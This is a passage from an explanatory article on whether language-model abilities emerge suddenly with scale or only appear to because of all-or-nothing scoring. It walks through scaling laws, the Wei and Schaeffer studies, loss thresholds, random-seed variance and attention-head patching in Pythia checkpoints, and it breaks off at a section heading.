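# Do neural network abilities emerge suddenly with scale, and is architecture search structured research or blind sampling?

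## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and most other prominent AI systems of the 2020s run on such networks. For about a decade, developers improved them mostly by scaling up, which means using more adjustable numbers in the network, more training data and more computing power. This practice has led to two disputes. One is about whether abilities such as arithmetic or coding appear abruptly as networks grow, or improve gradually in ways the usual tests don't detect. The other is about whether designing and training good networks is directed work in which each result builds on earlier ones, or is closer to drawing samples until one succeeds. Both disputes bear on whether anyone can foresee a sudden gain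 in what AI systems can do.

### Networks, training and loss

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength (the "weight") of its connection, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes on the result. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of parameters or more. The architecture is the network's design before its parameters have useful values. It specifies how many layers there are, what operation each performs and how they connect. Most leading models today use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts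 of the input that matter most for the current word.

The parameters start as random numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify the procedure for adjusting them but not how the network will produce the desired result. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in human-written text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over a great many tokens.

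The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. For every parameter, the procedure computes the slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.80, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. The procedure updates all the parameters at once, then repeats with the next batch of text. For the largest models, this continues for weeks or months.

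Users judge a language model by its performance on downstream tasks, which are practical tests such as adding numbers or fixing a program, rather than by its loss. Much of the first dispute arises because loss falls smoothly with scale, but task scores don't always improve smoothly.

### What more compute buys

"Compute" here means the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. When researchers train many models and plot the final loss of each against its compute, the best results at each level lie close to a simple curve, known as a scaling law:

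L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

C is compute, L(C) is the loss, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because human text is not fully predictable and even an ideal model would make some errors. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, fit this same form and call L₀ the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows.

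DeepMind researchers published a scaling law in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the law's floor as 1.69 and its exponent b as about 0.154. Ten to the power −0.154 is about 0.70, so a tenfold rise in compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.19, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.35 and the total loss to 2.04. The typical chance that the model gives to the correct next token then rises from about 11% to about 13%, with a ceiling near 18%. The loss falls steadily but slowly, and each halving of the reducible loss takes roughly ninety times as much compute.

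The single variable C hides a choice, because a developer can spend the same compute on a bigger model or on more data. The Chinchilla law treats the two separately:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. With compute held constant, the best split is the one where a little more of N and a little less of D no longer helps, which happens when α · A/N^α equals β · B/D^β. At that balance the two shrinking terms keep a constant ratio as compute grows, so they fall at the same rate, and the result is the one-variable law with b = αβ/(α + β). The law therefore describes well-run training. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) makes this explicit by keeping only the lowest loss at each level of compute before it fits the curve. A badly configured run will land above it.

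Including the floor can change the fitted exponent considerably. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper that made such curves famous, left it out and got an exponent of about 0.054 for the whole loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted a set of six models called Pythia with and without the floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. So even the well-behaved part of the subject depends somewhat on the choice of formula, as do forecasts far beyond the fitted models.

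A smooth loss curve also doesn't show whether abilities arrive smoothly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a model of learning in which a network picks up many separate skills, each possibly all at once. Some skills appear in the data more often than others, so the network learns them at different times and the average loss still falls smoothly.

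### Three kinds of suddenness

People who call an ability "sudden" may have any of three horizontal axes in mind.

One measure of scale is model size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Each score comes from a separate model that had finished training. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one, so these three scores alone cannot show how steeply performance rose between those two sizes.

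Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples, does badly on unseen ones for a long time, and then improves sharply on those. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2022 saw language models acquire the ability to continue a repeated sequence (after A B C A B, predict C) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that small transformers have often learned a partial solution before the loss drops. For example, a network learning to add long numbers may already get the final carry right and little else. How abrupt the change looks can depend on the set-up. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked one attention pattern in models of about a billion parameters and found that it developed abruptly in one model, but gradually when either the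 architecture or the training data was changed.

The last axis is calendar time. The public release of ChatGPT surprised many people, including AI researchers, and *Emergence* (2025) reports that some had thought such capabilities were a decade away.

These can occur separately. A grokking experiment can use a single network of fixed size on a toy problem like modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Performance jumps sharply during the run, but there is no second model to compare it with, and nothing changes for anyone outside the laboratory.

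An ability can jump across model sizes without jumping over time or during training. Suppose scores on a test rise from 10% to 80% over one tenfold increase in compute. The gain per year is the gain per tenfold increase multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year, so it depends on how fast developers increase compute. If they take ten years to increase it tenfold and release models throughout, the public sees a steady improvement of about seven points a year. The skill may also have built up gradually within each training run.

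The reverse can also happen. If a score rises smoothly with compute and within every training run, but a developer multiplies its training budget by a thousand between releases, customers get a jump that would not appear on either of the other two charts. Abilities can also jump from one date to the next without a new model. CSET points to chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to "think step by step" and which made existing models much better at mathematics with no further training. Size still played a part, since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that this technique beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Bengio and colleagues note that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than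 from larger models alone.

### Sharp, unpredictable, emergent

A sharp change in a curve is unpredictable only if people didn't know enough beforehand to expect it. Water, for example, freezes sharply at zero degrees, and nobody finds this surprising. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, draw the same distinction. They note that cognitive scientists who study how abilities arise from simpler processes also describe sharp breaks, but do not assume they are unpredictable.

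People can also be surprised by smooth progress if they misjudge how fast it is. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor. In 2021 the entrants badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022. A year later, their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. These results give little evidence about whether the models improved smoothly or suddenly.

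Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that the claim "larger models will show new abilities, unpredictably" cannot be tested, because it specifies neither the ability nor the size. That seems right about the general claim, but the objection is weaker against specific claims, which evidence can count against. One such claim is that models below a certain size score at chance on a given test and that their results gave no warning of how larger models would score. Here, "sudden emergence" means a sharp rise in a task score between model sizes, which the smaller models' results gave no basis to predict.

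Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The word also has an older and much wider meaning, and the two are often confused. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it belongs to the whole and is hard to see in the parts, as with the behaviour of an ant colony. Krakauer and colleagues stress that this sense requires no abrupt change. For them, emergence means that a new and simpler description of the system becomes possible, as when the equations for a fluid replace an account of every molecule. CSET points out that people design only a neural network's basic structure and training procedure, so every ability it acquires is emergent in the loose sense that nobody put it there by hand. This includes a grammar rule that a model learned slowly over a month of training. A report that a model can do something its developers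 never programmed is therefore not evidence that the ability appeared suddenly.

### From blind to structured search

The second dispute is also loosely worded, since "search" can mean anything from random sampling to systematic engineering. Search happens at two levels, first when a person or program looks for a good architecture and then when training looks for good parameter values. At either level, three features help show how blind or structured a procedure is.

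The first question is whether each trial uses earlier results. In random search, the program draws designs independently, tests each one and keeps the best, so earlier results don't affect later draws. Local search does use them, because it starts from a working design, tries a small change and keeps it if the result improves. Gradient descent does too, because every step starts where the last one ended and follows a measured slope.

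A procedure can have this mark without anyone learning anything from it, so it also matters whether knowledge carries over to new problems. A local search might find an excellent network for recognising images, but if its owner doesn't know why it works, they have nothing to go on when the next task is speech. Attention, by contrast, has been useful across several problems. Bengio and colleagues credit the transformer, which is built on attention, with significant improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition.

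The most demanding mark of structured research is the ability to predict how a trial will turn out before running it. Scaling laws make some such predictions possible. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that engineers compare designs on small models and small datasets because they expect the results to hold as both grow. OpenAI forecast the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Qiu and colleagues, working with far smaller networks, found that the loss curves of well-configured models of different sizes coincide almost exactly after rescaling, and that a departure from the common curve can reveal a poor choice of settings. But these forecasts are about enlarging a design that already exists. A scaling law fitted to other designs gives little help in predicting whether an untried design will work at all.

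### Why the two questions belong together

A forecaster who expects a leap in capability must say whether it would come from a larger model or a newly found design. The relevant evidence for larger models is how scores change with scale, and for new designs it is how people and programs have found designs so far. Arguing about what a billion-dollar architecture search would find requires both kinds of evidence.

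It is easy to misjudge whether a failing model needs more scale or a different design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did no better than chance when given one worked example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute, rose above chance without that change. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), recent studies have found that most proposed modelling and optimisation techniques shift the loss curve but leave its exponent, which sets how quickly loss falls with scale, essentially unchanged. A design that improved the exponent would have an advantage that grew with compute.

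## Do abilities appear suddenly with scale, or does the scoring make it look so?

Two papers from 2022 did most to establish the idea that abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers could forecast a model's loss quite accurately from scaling laws, yet couldn't predict which specific tasks it would be able to do. Their explanation is that performance on one task can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average.

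One of the paper's examples is three-digit addition, where GPT-3's score rose from 1% to 8% to 80% over three model sizes. Another is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The paper also cites Google models that write short programs. They solved 6% of a set of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

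Wei and colleagues collected many more cases in the same year. On the curves they call emergent, models score near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from small models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes Wei and colleagues' definition as the one that academic papers use most.

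Many of the cases came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. One of these tests, modified arithmetic, covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google family of models, the rise came at 68 billion. TruthfulQA, which is not part of BIG-bench, tests whether a model answers truthfully on questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3. The smaller Gopher models did no better than chance on it, and the largest beat chance by more than 20%.

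Such jumps were common but far from universal. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Performance jumped at some model size on 67 tasks and improved smoothly on 58. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. They found no clear pattern in the types of task that jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the best-known examples, had a relatively low share of tasks with jumps.

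### How many models lay behind each curve

Large models are expensive to train, so these curves have few points. Wei and colleagues had eight sizes of GPT-3, thirteen of LaMDA, four each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and three of PaLM. In Gopher's jump on TruthfulQA, three models scored near chance and the fourth scored above it. The fourth used about 43 times as much compute as the third, which has 7.1 billion parameters, so, as with three-digit addition, we can't tell how steeply the score rose in between. The LaMDA arithmetic curve is better evidence, because neighbouring models around the rise differ by only three to five times in compute. Even there, each point is a single model, which might have scored differently if trained with another random seed.

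BIG-bench's creators had tried to put a number on suddenness. They defined two measures, whose formulas appear in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Put a task's scores in order from the smallest model to the largest, and take the difference between each score and the next. Then:

linearity = R / (root mean square of the differences)

breakthroughness = R / (root median square of the differences)

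R is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Linearity divides R by the root mean square of the differences between consecutive scores, which is the square root of their average square. Breakthroughness uses the median square instead of the average. A single huge step inflates the average but barely changes the median, so breakthroughness is much higher than linearity for abrupt tasks and similar to it for gradual ones. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 get a 4 on both measures. Scores of 10, 11, 10, 11 and 50 have the same range, but their linearity is about 2 and their breakthroughness is 40.

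Both formulas use the order of the models but ignore the size gaps between them. A model family with a fortyfold gap before its largest member can therefore get a high breakthroughness score even if the ability grows evenly with each doubling of compute. Researchers also label the same task differently. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-bench's creators found high breakthroughness on a task about identifying chemical elements. Wei and colleagues listed that task among those that improve smoothly.

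The model size at which an ability appears also varies more than the charts suggested. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above it with less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. They also report that one team's instruction-following training helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but that another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attribute that to more training tokens and better data filtering.

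So a claim such as "this ability needs 100 billion parameters" applied only to the training recipes of the time. Wei and colleagues had already said this, and they did not claim that the threshold was fixed. The later, smaller models don't show whether performance rose abruptly within each model family.

### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from a model's chance of getting a single token right. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

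loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one, that probability is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer consists of L tokens and that the marker gives credit only if every one is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent of each other, the chance of full marks is p multiplied by itself L times:

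exact-match score ≈ p^L

A marker who counts wrong tokens instead finds about L × (1 − p) of them, and this number falls in a straight line as p rises. The same arithmetic applies to any task with L steps that must all succeed. For ten steps, the two ways of marking compare as follows.

| Chance that each step is right (p) | Expected wrong steps out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
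| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the expected number of mistakes falls from five to two, and the exact-match score gains 11 percentage points. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected number falls by only 1.5 more, yet the score gains 49 points. Someone who looks only at the last column will think the model learned almost nothing at first and then learned the task suddenly.

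A small test makes the effect stronger. At p = 0.50 the model gets about one answer in a thousand fully right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear unable to do the task at all. With wide gaps between large models as well, a smooth improvement in p is enough to produce curves much like the published ones.

The weak point in the derivation is its assumption that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If errors tend to occur together, the exact-match score will be higher than p^L. In the extreme case where a model gets all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the score equals p and the bend disappears. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the bend in a real curve comes from the scoring.

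### Testing the explanation on real models

The GPT-3 family was a natural test case because outsiders could query it and its arithmetic had supplied the most famous examples of apparently sudden abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved steadily instead.

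They also wrote many more test problems to measure very low scores. Even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would give. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. These results are good evidence that the arithmetic jump came largely from the scoring. But they come from four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so there are too few data points for the claim of smoothness as well as the claim of suddenness.

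For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-bench's tasks use 39 preferred measures. The team computed the breakthroughness score for each combination of task, measure and model family, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 measures. A separate list of jumps that Wei had marked by hand included only 4 measures. More than 92% of the jumps on that list were under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a model 1 if it puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

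The 92% is suggestive, but it needs to be compared with the share of all tasks that use those two measures. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The same paper also points out that about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will show a jump by chance.

The researchers also rescored several multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had appeared to jump. They used the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared. This result later became the most contested part of the paper.

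Their last experiment did the reverse and produced a jump by changing the scoring. They trained LeNets, small networks for recognising images, to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with the number of parameters. Then they changed the rule so that a network scored a point only if it classified all K digits in a set correctly. When K was 6, 8 or 10, the curve stayed flat and then climbed steeply. The last column of the table shows the same effect with tokens instead of images, but here the independence assumption is reasonable because the test images are unrelated. Small transformers that classified handwritten characters behaved the same way when the rule required every image in a short sequence to be right.

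The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make a smoothly growing skill appear to jump. They do not show whether a particular jump in a language model arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim no more than this, writing that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their argument concerns some of the previous claims.

### Why partial credit does not settle it

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their paper a year earlier and thought it incomplete. For three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out an answer, they replaced exact match with measures that give partial credit for similar wording, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are themselves abrupt. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any of them makes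 the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. Schaeffer and colleagues offer no similar analysis of a third measure, BLEURT, under which the jumps also appeared.

The 2022 paper also contains results that favour the sceptics. Wei and colleagues tracked the loss on six tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped. In all six, the loss had been falling at sizes where the score was still at chance, so the small models were improving in a way the score did not measure. But the researchers could not tell from the loss at what size the score would rise. On the tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the score jumped.

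Sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain by scoring, because the model makes one choice per question rather than having to get a long chain of tokens right. The all-or-nothing grade still flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option overtakes the others. But the average over hundreds of questions should rise gradually unless many of those flips happen at about the same scale, and the grade alone doesn't explain why they would.

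*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-bench tasks on which models improved gradually with 6 on which they improved abruptly. It tracked perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, for correct and incorrect options. On the abrupt tasks, accuracy rose sharply once the model's perplexity on general text had fallen below about 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LaMDA, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in smaller models and separated at the size where accuracy rose.

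A model may give every answer option a higher probability simply because it has become better at English. The probability of the correct answer then rises steadily, even though the model is no better at telling it from the others. A smooth rise in this measure is therefore poor evidence that the ability itself was growing.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted test scores against training loss instead of size. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training runs of 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss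 fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the team repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed flat while the loss was above the same threshold and rose once the loss fell below it. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues show why this proves little. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always chooses option A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has stopped being confident without reason. In their experiment, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss crossed the threshold.

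They then applied this reasoning to the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. On their reading, only the largest model had a better Brier score than it would get by assigning equal probability to every option, so the smooth curves mostly show models that are worse than guessing approaching the level of guessing. This reading depends on their assumption that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes, the argument has moved from whether a measure is continuous to how to interpret it against a baseline for the task.

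The threshold at a loss of 2.2 is good evidence that some abilities stay absent for much of training before they start to develop, and that more lenient scoring doesn't always reveal earlier progress. It is weaker evidence for a sudden jump, as in the popular picture, because scores climbed gradually as loss fell past the threshold. Model size matters only through its effect on loss, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold once it had trained for long enough.

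The study has other limits. Du and colleagues checked continuous measures on two multiple-choice exams but scored the word problems only by exact match. The evidence that scores improve once the loss falls below about 2.2 comes from three training runs, each tested repeatedly. The 28 smaller models that the team trained separately stayed close to chance on these four tests, so they support only the flat part of the curve. Other laboratories can't look for the same number in their own models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The team also examined two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not use them to confirm the threshold, because the Pythia models never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate versions.

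### Exact success and what anyone could have foreseen

Whether abilities emerge suddenly with scale is still disputed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Berti and colleagues point out that both sides have argued almost entirely from benchmark curves. Part of the disagreement is about which curve matters.

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 Windows on Theory essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases a little with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for weeks and then rises quickly. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the task requires reaching a fixed threshold.

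For many practical tasks, only a completely correct answer is useful. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Barak stresses reasoning in particular, because one error in a long chain of steps can send a model completely off track. In such tasks, users experience p^L, the chance that every part of the answer is right. The derivation explains why usefulness rises so steeply, but the rise is still real for them. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want from the answer, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

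The argument is stronger against the claim that the jump was unpredictable. Three-digit addition can serve as a test. If the exact-match score equals p^L and the loss per token follows a power law, then the negative logarithm of the score must also follow a power law. For GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80%, that logarithm is about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. It falls by a factor of 1.8 between 6 and 13 billion parameters. Extending the same power law to 175 billion parameters predicts a score of about 70%, close to the actual 80%. The prediction doesn't depend much on the rough figure of 1%, since starting from 0.5% or 2% gives about 80% or 55%.

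Someone with this formula and two very low scores would have expected a leap, which makes addition a doubtful case of sudden emergence. But this calculation relies on hindsight. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and the formula in 2023, and two scores alone could not have shown that the formula was the right one to use. A forecaster who plotted the same two scores against the logarithm of model size and drew a straight line through them would have predicted a score of only about 30%.

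Addition is also unusually easy to break into parts. The answer is a short row of digits that must each be right, so it is obvious what p and L stand for. Barak argues that for many real tasks, people don't know how to divide the work into simpler parts whose progress they could measure, especially before any model has completed the whole task. Without those parts, the formula can't be applied. A developer may then know the next model's loss precisely but not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

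## What happens inside a network when an ability appears?

Nearly every point on the curves in that debate comes from a single trained model. Retraining the same design on the same data with another random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The new model usually ends with about the same loss, but on some tasks one run learns the skill and another doesn't. A chart with one model per size therefore mixes the effect of size with luck.

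### One model size, two outcomes

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small transformers to add long numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, the test scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the test problems right. As they made the network wider or deeper, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size.

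An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that failed runs score 0.1 and successful runs 0.9, and that 5%, 50% and 95% of runs succeed at three model sizes. The average score is 0.1 + 0.8 × the success rate, so it climbs steadily from 0.14 to 0.50 to 0.86. But someone who trains one model per size will never see a score of 0.50, because every run scores either 0.1 or 0.9. The three results have a 90% chance of showing a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9. The jump is equally likely to come at the middle size or the largest, so two laboratories could run the same experiment and disagree about the size at which the ability appears.

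The researchers found real cases of this. On a task of counting upwards from one number to another, one series of models improved steadily with size and another jumped, although the two series differed only in their random seeds. The jump is real for an individual model, because it either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance that a model acquires the skill changes gradually. A laboratory that can afford only one very large training run sees only one of the possible outcomes.

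When the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, the addition runs still split into two groups, so all-or-nothing marking didn't create the clusters.

Highly successful runs on the addition task did appear suddenly with size, once the network had three layers or each layer had two attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention). On the counting task, networks with a single layer did almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count twice as far, however wide they were. So some skills do seem to need a minimum size. In these experiments, that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and a chart with one run per size would overestimate it.

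A larger network isn't always more likely to succeed. When the researchers widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the share of successful runs fell and then rose again, while the average score among the successful runs improved throughout.

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One failed to give answers in the required format and scored near zero, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around the guessing level or higher. This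 is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, since the 80 runs shared most of their starting weights and much of the split came from answer format rather than knowledge.

A grammar experiment showed that scale can make each network more consistent without making every network correct. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% correct on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero.

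### Finding the moment of change

These experiments compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment during training when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies (checkpoints) from different stages of training. They studied five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten random seeds at each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, which are close together early on and 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

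One task was to copy a string of numbers. The prompt contained the string once in full and then again without its last number, which the model had to supply. The team counted the ability as having emerged in a run if the final checkpoint gave the correct number a higher probability than any other token. They then used a binary search to find the first correct checkpoint, starting in the middle of training and moving to an earlier checkpoint after a right answer or a later one after a wrong answer. They took the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it as the point of emergence. Searching 154 checkpoints this way takes about eight tests. The method works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it, and the team checked that this held.

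All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy. At smaller sizes, some seeds learned before training ended and others did not. The timing varied widely between seeds of the same size, but larger models learned earlier on average. A companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), adds that all the runs at a given size reached similar training losses, so the loss could not be used to tell which ones had learned to copy.

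The change within a run was sharp. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within about 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring didn't create the jump. However, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the rise was smooth within those steps.

The team found the same pattern on three other tasks. One was to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt, which even small models learned early. Another was to give the next number in a numbered list. The last was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, which most runs at around 124 million parameters never learned.

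### What the earlier checkpoint lacked

The team examined the attention heads to find out what had changed. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those tokens in proportion. Before the copying ability emerged, the relevant heads spread their weight roughly evenly. Afterwards, one put most of its weight on the previous token, and another put most of its weight on the token to be copied.

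This could have been a side effect, so the researchers tested it by patching. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded one head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before it, forcing that head to use the recorded pattern and leaving the rest of the network alone. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, repeated this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effects. They left out heads that had only shifted attention to the first token of the prompt, which is common and has little to do with the task. When they patched the selected heads together, the older checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance.

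The rest of the older network could therefore already use the right attention patterns, although the network didn't have them yet. But the older checkpoint was only one step back in the series, so the experiment doesn't show how long the other parts had been ready or whether they had developed gradually. The team also picked the 16 heads because each one helped on that prompt. Some improvement was therefore likely, so the evidence is how much of the gap the heads closed.

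Most of these tests used a single prompt. When the team tried several copying prompts on the same model, the correct answers appeared at different points in training. The important heads were only partly the same. In seven runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the sets of heads for two prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets. A test made up of hundreds of prompts would therefore probably show a more gradual rise than any single prompt.

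Ten seeds also give only a rough idea of the success rate at each size. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and even ten out of ten are compatible with a rate of 70%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary. The team leaves open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated skills in the same way.

### Why the right pattern takes so long to find

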